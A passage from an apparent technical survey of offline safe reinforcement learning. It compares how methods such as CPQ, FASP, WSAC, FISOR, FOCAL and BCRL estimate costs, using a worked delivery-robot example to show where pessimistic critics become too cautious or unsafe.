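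$$\min_{Q_c}\max_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q_c - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c\right)^2\right] - \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \nu}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right] - 1.5\,\kappa\right).$$

The first term fits the critic to the logged costs. The second raises the estimated costs of flagged actions, and its weight $\alpha$ grows until the average of these estimates reaches 1.5 times the cost limit $\kappa$.

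The reward critic then ignores the future reward of any action whose estimated cost is above the limit:

$$\min_{Q_r}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q_r(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a') \le \kappa\}\,Q_r(s',a')\right]\right)^2\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The policy uses the same filter:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}\left[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s,a) \le \kappa\}\,Q_r(s,a)\right].$$

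An action above the limit therefore scores zero. This is pessimistic only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. In a task where the robot received a negative reward for every minute on the road, zero would be the best possible score, and the filter would make the policy favor the actions it was meant to exclude.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their cost critic is "distorted". It also overestimates the cost of logged actions that resemble the flagged ones. They got poor results when they combined this critic with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, so CPQ uses the critic only to decide whether an action's estimated cost is above or below the limit.

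With accurate estimates, CPQ works well for the delivery robot. Speeding has a cost of 1, above the limit of 0.1, so it scores 0, while slowing scores 10. Once the policy slows at the crossing, the short route from the depot has a cost of 0 and the robot always takes it. The policy earns 10 per trip, the same as under the hard constraint, because CPQ applies the limit to every action.

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots that had to limit the torque on their joints. Half the data for each robot came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one that earned more reward. CPQ earned more reward within the limit than the methods it was compared with. Its torque sometimes ended up below the limit, which they attribute to CPQ mistaking some actions in the data for actions outside it.

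### How a false alarm spreads

Slowing is the less common action at the crossing, with ten of the 50 logged decisions there. Suppose that the autoencoder flags it. In a problem small enough to store each value separately, minimising the cost loss adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$$

to the target for every flagged action, where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. If slowing is the only flagged action at the crossing, $\nu = 1$ and $\pi_\beta = 0.2$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.06 raises its cost from 0 to 0.15, which is the target of 1.5 times the limit. The next table assumes that the robot slows whenever it reaches the crossing.

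| State and action | True cost | Estimated cost | True reward value | Estimated reward value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, slow | 0 | 0.15 | 10 | 10 |
| Crossing, speed | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Depot, short route | 0 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Depot, long route | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both actions at the crossing now have an estimated cost above the limit of 0.1, so neither contributes reward to the estimates at the depot. The short route's estimated reward drops from 10 to 0, although the log contains 50 trips that took it. The inflated cost also carries back to the short route and would exclude it even if its reward had not dropped. The robot therefore takes the long route every time and earns 4 per trip, less than the 5 it would earn by imitating the safe trips.

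The problem is worse at the crossing, where slowing and speeding both score zero, so the policy could choose either. If the long route did not exist, the robot would reach the crossing on every trip and might speed every time. Too much pessimism can therefore make a policy unsafe as well as idle. Under the theorem that accompanies CPQ, the policy's estimated cost ends up within the limit, but only if every state has at least one action that passes the filter.

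Small errors compound in longer tasks. If the filter wrongly removes a share $f$ of the policy's actions at every step, regardless of their value, each backup multiplies future reward by $\gamma(1-f)$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the filter wrongly removes 5% of actions, the estimated value falls to $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.95)$, about 17. The policy becomes short-sighted and gives up distant rewards that it could have reached safely. It can limit this loss by switching to actions that pass the filter, if such actions exist and lead to the same rewards.

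The error rate may well be higher than 5%. Xu and colleagues set the threshold $d$ at a percentile of the divergences in the log. The 75th percentile, which puts a quarter of the logged actions above the threshold, worked best. The 50th was too strict and the 99th too tolerant.

Later tests show both kinds of failure. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for CPQ on nine DSRL tasks. Rewards are scaled so that 0 matches the worst return on record for the task, and costs are scaled so that 1 is the limit. CPQ scored 0.00 for both reward and cost on one task with a simulated ant robot. It exceeded the cost limit on four other tasks, including a cost of 15.31 for a hopping robot. These scores fit the mechanism above but do not prove it, because the cost critic may also have missed real dangers.

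### Penalties in both critics

Tao and colleagues keep CPQ's idea of raising the cost of suspicious actions but change how they find these actions and what they do to the reward. Their method, FASP, first gives every logged step a warning score,

$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{0 \le t < H} 0.95^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

which is the largest cost over the next $H$ steps of the log, counting later costs for less. A step is unsafe if its score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. For a cost of 1, this marks the violation and the 13 steps before it.

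A conditional variational autoencoder then generates artificial state-action pairs. A classifier trained on the warning labels picks out the unsafe ones. To obtain out-of-distribution pairs, FASP asks the autoencoder for warning scores and remaining costs beyond the range in the log, and keeps the results that it reconstructs badly. Both critics train on the log and on this generated set $G$, under the conditions

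$$\mathbb{E}_{G}\left[Q_c\right] \ge \epsilon_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{G}\left[Q_r\right] \le \epsilon_r .$$

The first keeps the average estimated cost of the suspicious pairs high, and the second keeps their average estimated reward low. (In the printed training loss, the reward penalty has the same sign as the cost penalty, which would raise the estimated reward and is presumably a misprint.) Because the critics' estimates are already pessimistic, the policy can use an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, without a filter that could turn a slight overestimate into a total loss of reward.

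Tao and colleagues also derive how low the reward must go. If an unsafe action leads to harm within $H^*$ steps, the condition is

$$\epsilon_r < r_{\max} - \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives about −0.15 for harm within 14 steps and −1.73 for harm within 100, because a slower path to disaster leaves more time to collect reward. The formula offers a rationale for the size of the penalty, but only as a rough guide. Its proof treats $\epsilon_r$ as the reward at every step after the harm, whereas the method caps an average of long-term values, and a user rarely knows $H^*$.

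One experiment varied the threshold of the warning score. Each entry in the table gives the normalised reward and then the normalised cost.

| Threshold | Car on a circular track | Point robot seeking a goal | Running ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
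| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The ant has no cost and no reward at the strictest setting. The best setting also differs between tasks. At 0.75, the car stays within the limit but the other two robots exceed it. The standard setting of 0.5 lowers the car's reward by a third, for more safety than the limit requires.

A second experiment reduced the amount of data in three simulated driving tasks. With a quarter of the log, a policy cloned from safe trajectories exceeded the limit, while FASP stayed within it. The results show that FASP works as a whole, with the lowest average cost of the eleven methods compared. No experiment removed the cost penalty, the reward penalty or both, so it is unclear how much of FASP's performance comes from pessimism in the critics. The warning labels or the generated data might explain much of it.

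### Conservative costs as a way to sort states

At the crossing, CPQ failed because it had no rule for a state in which every action's estimated cost is too high. *Divide and Conquer* (Zhu, Ying and Wei) supplies one. Its method, SEVPO, learns conservative cost values and uses them to separate safe states from the rest. In safe states it maximises reward under the cost constraint, with selective regularisation. In all other states it ignores reward and looks for the escape path with the least cost. Zheng and colleagues had already divided their objective in a similar way, but by whether a state is feasible rather than by a conservative estimate of total cost.

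In the delivery example's false alarm, a rule of this kind would classify the crossing as unsafe, because even its lowest-cost action has an estimated cost of 0.15. The robot would then slow down, because slowing has the lower estimated cost. One of the two estimates is too high, but their order is still correct. Sorting states this way makes excessive caution less dangerous, but it does not recover the reward lost at the depot. The long route still makes the depot a safe state, the short route still appears to break the limit, and the robot still earns 4 instead of 10.

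Zhu and colleagues report high reward and strict safety across logs of different quality. They also trained a policy for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, entirely from offline data and ran it in changing surroundings. Nearly all other evidence in this literature comes from simulators.

### Pessimism relative to a reference policy

CPQ and FASP both push cost estimates towards a fixed number. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask whether the new policy looks worse than a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy. For a critic $f$, their method, WSAC, computes

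$$L(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right],$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the new policy's actions in $s$. The policy maximises

$$L(\pi, f_r) - \lambda \max\{L(\pi, f_c),\, 0\},$$

so it pays a penalty only if it appears more costly than the logged behaviour. Among the critics that roughly agree with the data, the method looks for the reward critic that makes the new policy compare worst with the log and the cost critic that makes it look most costly by comparison. A coefficient $\beta$ controls how closely the critics must satisfy the Bellman equation. To enforce this, WSAC tries many ways of weighting the data and penalises the largest average error it finds.

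In the earlier false alarm example, slowing has an estimated cost of 0.15. The average estimated cost of the logged actions at the crossing is $0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.83$, so always slowing has an estimated cost 0.68 lower there. At the depot, the short route's estimated cost is 0.075 higher than the average for the logged actions. Over all 150 logged decisions, the estimated cost of taking the short route and slowing averages about 0.18 lower than that of the logged actions. The policy therefore incurs no penalty for this combination, which CPQ ruled out on the same estimates.

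The guarantee has the same relative form. With high probability, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the reference and incurs at most as much cost, apart from errors that shrink as the dataset grows and as optimisation improves, and an extra cost of up to $1/((1-\gamma)\lambda)$. It rests on several assumptions:

- The logged samples are independent draws from the behaviour policy's visitation distribution.
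- The critics can represent the true values of every policy under consideration, at least approximately.
- The log covers the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and the weights that WSAC tries include the reference policy's visitation ratios.
- The policy update does nearly as well, averaged over training, as the reference policy would have done against the same critics.

The third assumption is much weaker than the usual requirement that the log cover every policy the algorithm might consider. As Wei and colleagues point out, full coverage would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action.

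The guarantee does not include the operator's cost limit. If the reference is the behaviour policy, the delivery robot is guaranteed a reward of about 7.8 at a cost of about 0.4, which is four times the limit. If the reference always takes the short route and slows, the guarantee is a reward of 10 at no cost, but the log covers this policy less well. The main error term grows with the root mean square of the visitation ratios, which is about 2.1 for this policy and 1 for the behaviour policy, so the operator would need about 4.5 times as much data for the same precision.

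Wei and colleagues tested a version that departs from the theory. It replaces the search over weightings with an ordinary squared error and keeps $\lambda$ between 1 and 20. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 20$, the extra cost in the guarantee could be as large as 5, on a scale where no policy's cost exceeds 1. They also add an overestimate to the cost critic and set its value separately for each task, between 28 and 32. This brings back the fixed amount of pessimism that the relative comparison was meant to replace.

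In tests on four DSRL tasks, WSAC stayed within the cost limit on all of them and CPQ on two. When a point robot had to push a box, CPQ exceeded the limit with a cost of 2.39 and earned a reward of −0.01. WSAC's reward on that task was only 0.07. Wei and colleagues also changed parts of WSAC one at a time in a small problem with a cost limit of 0.1. Without the weighted Bellman error, the cost rose from 0.014 to 0.323 and the reward fell from 0.788 to 0.684. Replacing the one-sided cost penalty made no measurable difference, so safety in this test came mainly from making the critics fit the data.

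### The size of the penalty

The case for deliberate pessimism is that a missed danger can be far worse than a missed reward, depending on the harm. Suppose that driving through the car park would earn the robot 13 per trip, 3 more than slowing on the short route, but that each trip causes some harm with probability $q$. If the operator values that harm at 2, the penalty for speeding at the constrained optimum, the detour is worth taking whatever $q$ is. If the harm is a collision that the operator values at 1,000, the detour is worth taking only if $q$ is below 0.3%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,000 trips through the car park without a collision, and the log contains no such trips. When the possible harm is severe, an algorithm can therefore reasonably refuse an action that lacks data, even without an estimate of the danger.

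The argument is much weaker for actions that appear occasionally in the log, like slowing at the crossing, because the log contains some evidence about them, which the penalty can override. The argument also depends on the policy having a harmless fallback. A delivery robot can wait at the depot, but a ship that stops in a busy strait becomes a hazard.

No principle determines how pessimistic these methods should be. The user has to choose CPQ's cost target of 1.5 times the limit, its percentile for unusual actions, FASP's warning threshold and WSAC's added cost. Experiments with CPQ and FASP show that some of these choices determine whether a policy is unsafe, useful or idle. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, describe the same dilemma in offline learning without a cost limit, where regularisation that is too weak leaves values overestimated and regularisation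 that is too strong reduces learning to behaviour cloning. They argue for varying its strength from state to state because data quality varies too. Guan (2024), in *POCE*, presents a method for handling several constraints at once, partly as a way to reduce the work of tuning extra parameters.

Without a simulator, an operator would have to choose these settings by off-policy evaluation, but the log contains little or no data on the actions that the penalty concerns. Even where further trials are possible, a bad start from offline training can make it harder to learn from them. *Marvel* (2024) studies safe policies that continue to learn by trial after offline training. It identifies erroneous value estimates as one of two main obstacles and realigns the critics before the trials begin.

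## Safety critics that inherit the dangers of past behaviour

CPQ's false alarms began with an action that was rare in the log, but a safety critic can also overestimate cost when every action involved is common. The costs in a log depend on what the behaviour policy did next, so a critic fitted to them predicts the harm that would follow if the old behaviour continued. A more careful policy will cause less harm, so the unsafe behaviour in the data makes the critic too pessimistic about it.

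In the delivery example, the short route has a cost value of 0.8 because 40 of the 50 robots that took it sped through the crossing. A robot that slows there incurs zero cost on the same route. A million trips in the same proportions would still give 0.8, because that is the correct cost of the short route for the policy that produced the log.

The error does most damage to methods that evaluate the behaviour policy and improve on it only once. At the crossing, the critic correctly gives slowing a cost of 0, so suppose the new policy always slows there. At the depot, the critic still charges 0.8 for the short route, and a limit of 0.1 leaves room for it on only one trip in eight. The robot then earns

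$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 10 = 4.75$$

per trip at no cost, less than half of the 10 it could safely earn.

In longer tasks, a critic trained on past behaviour can overestimate the danger of almost every state. If the behaviour policy has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, its chance of a violation within 100 steps is about 63%, even from a state where a careful policy would never break the rule. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for control barrier functions, which are positive in states that a controller can keep safe and negative elsewhere. A barrier fitted to the average logged outcome reflects how the behaviour policy acted and does not account for other available actions that would have kept more states safe.

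The methods in this section estimate the cost of the most careful behaviour that the log already contains. If they instead alternated between evaluating and improving a new policy, each evaluation would depend on actions that the policy prefers but the log may lack, which would bring back the errors of distribution shift.

### Leaning towards the lowest logged cost

The usual tool for this comes from work on reward. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, wanted the value of the best logged action in each state without asking a critic about any other action. Their method, IQL, uses an expectile, an average that weights errors above and below it unequally. The expectile of a random quantity $x$ is the number $m$ that minimises

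$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_t(x-m)\right], \qquad \rho_t(u) = \begin{cases} t\,u^2 & \text{if } u > 0 \\ (1-t)\,u^2 & \text{if } u \le 0. \end{cases}$$

At $t = 0.5$, the expectile is the ordinary average. It approaches the highest value $x$ can take as $t$ approaches 1, and the lowest as $t$ approaches 0. IQL uses a high $t$ for reward, while a safety critic uses a low one.

At the crossing, 80% of the logged actions have a cost of 1 and 20% have a cost of 0. The expectile is the point where the weighted errors on the two sides balance:

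$$0.8\,t\,(1-m) = 0.2\,(1-t)\,m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{0.8\,t}{0.2+0.6\,t}.$$

| Weight $t$ on errors above the estimate | Estimated cost of the short route |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.027 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |

The estimate falls below the limit of 0.1 only if $t$ is under about 0.027, which makes an error below the estimate count at least 36 times as much as an error above it. The required $t$ depends on how common the careful action is. If only one logged robot in fifty had slowed, $t$ would have to be under about 0.0023. The share of careful actions differs from state to state, but these methods normally use a single $t$ for the whole task.

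Lowering $t$ further makes the estimate depend more heavily on a few trips. At $t = 0.01$, the trips of the ten robots that slowed carry 96% of the total weight. If slowing had a danger that did not show up in those ten trips, the estimate would not reflect it.

IQL fits two networks in turn. In the version for cost, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\rho_t\big(Q_c(s,a)-V_c(s)\big)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\big(c+\gamma V_c(s')-Q_c(s,a)\big)^2\right].$$

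The left-hand loss takes the expectile over the logged actions in a state. The right-hand loss uses an ordinary squared error, so $Q_c$ averages over the next states that may follow an action. Both losses use only logged actions. Because $V_c(s')$ feeds into $Q_c(s,a)$, the lower cost at the crossing reaches the depot, and repeated backups carry it as far back as needed. Kostrikov and colleagues found that repeated backups matter for reward. Methods that improved on the behaviour policy only once did well on simple locomotion tasks but very poorly on tasks that required joining parts of several mediocre trajectories.

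### Reachability critics

Under a rule that applies in every state, the useful quantity is the worst violation ahead, measured by the function $h$ from the first section. The reachability value of an action is

$$Q_h^*(s,a) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{k}\ h(s_k), \qquad s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a .$$

The policy $\pi$ is followed after the action $a$, and the minimum corresponds to the most careful continuation, so the definition does not depend on past behaviour. If speeding counts as a violation, the crossing is a feasible state even though most of the logged robots sped there.

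Past behaviour can return when an algorithm estimates this value from data. FISOR, the feasibility-guided method of Zheng and colleagues, replaces the minimum over actions with a low expectile over logged actions, at $t = 0.1$. Its backup is

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\},$$

where $V_h$ is the expectile. FISOR trains this critic before the policy and independently of the reward. The policy then reweights the behaviour policy, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ proportional to $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$ and

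$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\left(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\right)\,\mathbf{1}\{Q_h(s,a) \le 0\} & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \\ \exp\left(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\right) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

The advantage $A_r = Q_r - V_r$ measures how much an action's predicted reward exceeds the state's value. $A_h$ does the same for violations, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how strongly the policy favours better actions. In a feasible state, FISOR discards unsafe actions and gives more weight to the remaining actions with higher reward. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and gives more weight to actions with smaller violations. A diffusion model learns the reweighted policy. At each step it generates 16 actions, and the robot executes the one with the lowest predicted violation.

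Zheng and colleagues tested the parts of FISOR separately. On eight simulated robot tasks, they replaced the reachability critic with an ordinary cost critic. Average normalised reward dropped from 0.39 to −0.03, and the policy exceeded the cost limit on two tasks where FISOR had met it. The cost critic had classed far too many states as infeasible. In another test, they gave zero weight to data from infeasible states. The policy then exceeded the limit on five of six tasks with a simulated car, because it had never learned how to recover.

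One weakness of FISOR is that it trains the reward critic separately, on the whole log and with no safety rule. At the depot, the critic therefore values the short route at close to 12, the reward for speeding, although FISOR prevents the robot from speeding. This does no harm when the long route's reward is 4, because the short route earns 10 without speeding. If the long route's reward were 11, the policy would still favour the short route and earn only 10.

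### Where the feasibility boundary falls

A state counts as feasible in FISOR when $V_h \le 0$, and what that means in practice depends on the numbers chosen for $h$. Keswani and colleagues take their values of −1 and 25 from FISOR, and with these the backup has a simple solution. Let $F$ be the expected value of $\gamma^N$ from the analysis of the safety paradox, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation and $\gamma^N$ is 0 if no violation ever comes. For a fixed policy,

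$$V_h = 26F - 1,$$

so a state passes as feasible when $F$ is at most $1/26$, or about 3.8%.

The same conversion applies to expectiles. For the delivery robot, at $t = 0.1$ and with no discounting, the expectile at the crossing is 0.308, so $V_h = 26 \times 0.308 - 1 = 7$. FISOR would class the crossing as infeasible and rule out the short route, so the robot would take the long route for a reward of only 4. At this setting, a state like the crossing counts as feasible only if at least about 74% of the logged actions there are safe. For the crossing to count as feasible with the actual log, $t$ would have to be below 0.01.

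The calculation treats the crossing in isolation, but a neural network shares information between similar states, so the calculation does not predict how FISOR will behave on a large task. It does agree in direction with the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, where giving more weight to the lowest values made the policy less conservative and hardly affected its safety.

Discounting moves the boundary the other way. If a violation is certain but lies $N$ steps ahead, then $V_h = 26\gamma^N - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this becomes negative once $N$ exceeds 324, and the critic accepts a state from which a violation is unavoidable. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that discounted reachability values shrink as the horizon grows, leaving smaller margins for telling safe states from unsafe ones, and that in some formulations the threshold no longer matches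 an exact definition of safety. Its method, MoViL, avoids discounting by repeatedly shrinking a set of states estimated to be safe.

### From critic to policy

Even a good critic can produce a poor policy if the step between them magnifies its errors. FISOR's weights are exponential in the estimated advantage. Suppose that this estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\eta$ be the temperature, the number that divides the advantage inside the exponential. Keswani and colleagues derive the variance of the resulting update. Relative to its average size, the update has a standard deviation of

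$$\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\eta^2}-1}.$$

When $\sigma$ equals $\eta$ this is 1.3, and when $\sigma$ is twice $\eta$ it is 7.3. A few transitions with accidentally high estimates can then dominate training. Implementations usually cap the weights, which limits the variance but gives the same weight to all actions that reach the cap, however much their estimates differ.

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's kind of critic and changes how the policy learns from it. The policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the logged action $a$ as $\hat a$. In states that the critic considers feasible, FOCAL minimises

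$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r\, Q_r(s,\hat a),$$

and in states that it considers infeasible,

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h\, Q_h(s,\hat a).$$

The squared distance keeps the policy near the logged action, while the critic's gradient moves it towards more reward or a smaller violation. Each transition uses one critic, so nobody has to choose a weight between reward and safety. The critic's errors no longer pass through an exponential, and the bound on the update's variance grows only in proportion to their variance.

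Following the critic's slope requires evaluating it at actions near the logged ones, which FISOR's weighting avoids during training. For a feasible transition, FOCAL keeps the training target within $\lambda_r L_r/2$ of the logged action, where $L_r$ is the steepest slope of the reward critic. The target's estimated violation can still rise by up to $\lambda_r L_r L_h/2$, where $L_h$ is the steepest slope of the violation critic, so it may end up slightly above zero. These bounds apply only to the training targets, not to the actions the policy later generates.

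FOCAL handles that risk when it chooses an action. It generates several candidate actions, discards those with a positive estimated violation, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it takes the one with the smallest estimated violation. Near the edge of the feasible region, it also makes its candidates less random. FISOR always executes its safest candidate, even far from danger, so it gives up more reward there than FOCAL does. FOCAL is also faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a simulated walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

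On two tasks, Keswani and colleagues restored capped exponential weights to FOCAL and left everything else unchanged. The cost then varied more during training and rose above the limit several times, while standard FOCAL's cost stayed below it. Like the other DSRL tests, these measured the average cost per episode, so they do not show that FOCAL obeys a rule in every state.

An overly pessimistic critic can also make FOCAL discard safe examples from training. FOCAL drops any safe action in a state that it considers infeasible, because it treats the two estimates as contradictory. They would be contradictory if $V_h$ were the exact minimum over actions, but an expectile always lies above the minimum when the actions differ, so the combination can occur without any fitting error. With FISOR's $t$ of 0.1, the crossing has a $V_h$ of 7 and slowing has a $Q_h$ of −1. FOCAL would drop the ten trips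 that slowed there and imitate the forty that sped, and only the slope of the violation critic would push the policy towards a lower speed. The final filter might still find a slow action among the candidates, but the policy would have learned to propose fast ones.

### The cost of the same policy that earns the reward

For a rule without exceptions, it is enough to know the smallest achievable violation, but a positive cost limit needs more care. At the crossing, a high expectile of reward approaches 12 because the robots that earned the most reward sped, and a low expectile of cost approaches 0 because the safest robots slowed. No policy achieves both, so an algorithm that combined the two estimates would wrongly predict the reward of speeding with the cost of slowing.

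*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses this mismatch by estimating cost under the same implicit policy as reward. An expectile is a weighted average of the actions' values, and its weights define this policy, which is implicit because the algorithm never writes it down. At the delivery robot's crossing, a reward expectile that puts a weight of 0.9 on errors above the estimate and 0.1 on errors below it gives speeding a weight of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and slowing a weight of $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The implicit policy therefore speeds 97% of the time, so its true cost is 0.97, which is higher than the log's.

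The implicit update itself therefore has to account for safety. Suppose it subtracts 3 from an action's value for each unit of cost. Slowing is then worth 10 and speeding 9, so slowing gets the larger weight. The implicit policy speeds on 31% of its visits to the crossing and earns a reward of about 10.6 at a cost of 0.31. The cost is still above the limit, and favouring the better action more strongly would lower it, but both numbers now describe one policy that the robot could follow.

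C2IQL also corrects for discounting. Liu and colleagues identify a further source of error in using critics that estimate discounted cost when the limit applies to the undiscounted total. C2IQL trains an additional model to reconstruct the undiscounted cost from the discounted values. It also conditions on the constraint to handle changing limits.

### Feasibility with a cost budget

Brahmanage and Kumar extend the idea of a feasible set to a cost budget. Their method, BCRL, starts with the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from a state, $V_c^*(s)$, or after an action, $Q_c^*(s,a)$. Given a remaining budget $\delta$, a state is feasible if $V_c^*(s) \le \delta$ and an action is allowed if $Q_c^*(s,a) \le \delta$. The policy maximises reward among the allowed actions. BCRL needs no Lagrange multiplier because the feasible set does not depend on the policy being learned.

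The difficult part is updating the budget. The natural rule subtracts each cost as it occurs and divides by $\gamma$ to allow for discounting. This works when everything is deterministic but can fail when chance plays a part. Suppose that a new road is icy one day in ten and that ice causes an unavoidable cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.1, so an operator with a limit of 0.1 would allow the road. Under the natural rule, the robot still has a budget of 0.1 after it has seen the road surface. On dry days it could spend this on some later risk, and the expected total would be

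$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19.$$

Brahmanage and Kumar replace the rule with

$$\delta' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The new budget is the lowest expected cost the robot can achieve from its current state, plus any slack it had before. On the icy road there is no slack, so the budget becomes 1 on icy days and 0 on dry ones, and the expected total stays at 0.1. They prove that any policy restricted to allowed actions then meets the original limit, provided that the limit is achievable and the cost values are exact.

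The guarantee reduces reward somewhat. With a budget of 0.1, the delivery robot may slow at the crossing but may never speed, because speeding has an expected cost of 1. It therefore earns 10 per trip instead of 10.2, the same as under the hard constraint. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested BCRL in a small grid world where they could compute the best policy exactly. BCRL matched that policy when movement was predictable and did slightly worse when movement was noisy.

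To learn from a log, BCRL estimates the two cost values with the pair of losses above. It then trains a second critic and a policy to maximise reward, with the budget as an extra input. BCRL assigns each logged transition a random budget between its own estimated cost and the highest possible cost. A speeding decision therefore enters training only with budgets of 1 or more, and the method discards no data. The reward critic also learns how much reward the robot can collect within a given budget, which FISOR's reward critic does not.

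BCRL still depends on the expectile. At $t = 0.1$, the short route appears to have a cost of 0.31, which exceeds the budget, so the robot takes the long route. At $t = 0.01$, the short route fits within the budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait. BCRL reached the destination in 88% of runs, compared with 73% for CAPS, the next best method. Its rate of close encounters with other ships was 0.26, below the human crews' 0.30 but above the 0.23 for CAPS.

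### When the danger is chance and not choice

The expectile lowers the estimated cost on the assumption that a careful policy can choose the better outcomes. If every robot instead approached the crossing in the same way, and a brake fault made it speed through 80% of the time, the log would contain the same 40 costly trips and 10 free ones. No policy could then achieve an expected cost below 0.8 on the short route.

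| Estimate for the short route | If speeding is a choice | If speeding is chance |
|---|---|---|
| True cost under the most careful policy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average over logged outcomes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expectile over logged outcomes, $t=0.01$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average over outcomes, then expectile over actions, $t=0.01$ | 0.04 | 0.8 |

Taking an expectile over outcomes gives a danger estimate near zero for a route that goes wrong four times in five. Kostrikov and colleagues warned of the same problem with reward, where a high value may come from a lucky transition that no action can reproduce. Their two losses solve it by separating variation in outcomes from variation in actions. The squared error first averages over everything that may follow an action, which gives approaching the crossing a cost of 0.8. The expectile then compares actions, and since there is only one here, the estimate stays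 at 0.8.

BCRL, FISOR and FOCAL all average over next states before taking the expectile. With the brake fault, FISOR's critic would give the crossing a value of $26 \times 0.8 - 1 = 19.8$ and correctly class it as infeasible. But it would also class a state as feasible when the chance of violation under the best policy is as high as 3.8%, because the average over outcomes can be negative even when some outcomes are positive. Reachability critics of this kind therefore enforce a hard rule only when outcomes are deterministic.

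V-OCBF takes its expectile over logged next states in a single step, so it has no such protection. If a safe passage scores 1 and a violation scores −1, an expectile with a weight of 0.9 on the higher values gives the crossing a score of 0.38 and marks it as safe, despite its 80% chance of failure. The expectile is still more robust than the maximum, and Tayal and colleagues offer it for that reason, recognising that relying on the best observed outcome is brittle when disturbances affect the data.

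MoViL combines the effects of action choice and chance when it classifies states, but separates them when it selects actions. Its state classifier estimates how often a logged action leads to a safe next state, and would accept the crossing if the minimum frequency were 20% or lower. The proof that accepted states are safe assumes deterministic transitions. A separate network, trained without the unequal weights, scores each action by its probability of success. It would give approaching the crossing a score of 0.2, so any higher threshold would rule that action out.

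Averaging first also relies on the critic to pool the outcomes of similar actions, because a log with continuous states and actions almost never contains the same state-action pair twice. If the critic fits each logged outcome too closely, its estimates for nearly identical actions will differ because of luck, and a low expectile will then select the actions with lucky outcomes. A very small $t$ makes this worse, but may be necessary if careful actions are rare in the log.

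## Correcting visitation frequencies under a cost limit

Every cost critic estimates future cost under a particular behaviour, whether that of the old policy or the most careful logged actions, so its estimate is wrong for a policy that behaves differently. Distribution correction estimation (DICE) methods instead estimate how often a new policy would reach each logged state and action, then reweight the log to match.

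### The visitation ratio

The visitation ratio of a policy $\pi$ is its visitation frequency divided by the frequency in the log, $d^D$:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)} .$$

If $\pi$ visits a pair twice as often as the log does, the ratio is 2. Weighting each logged reward by this ratio gives the average reward of $\pi$, because the log's own frequency cancels:

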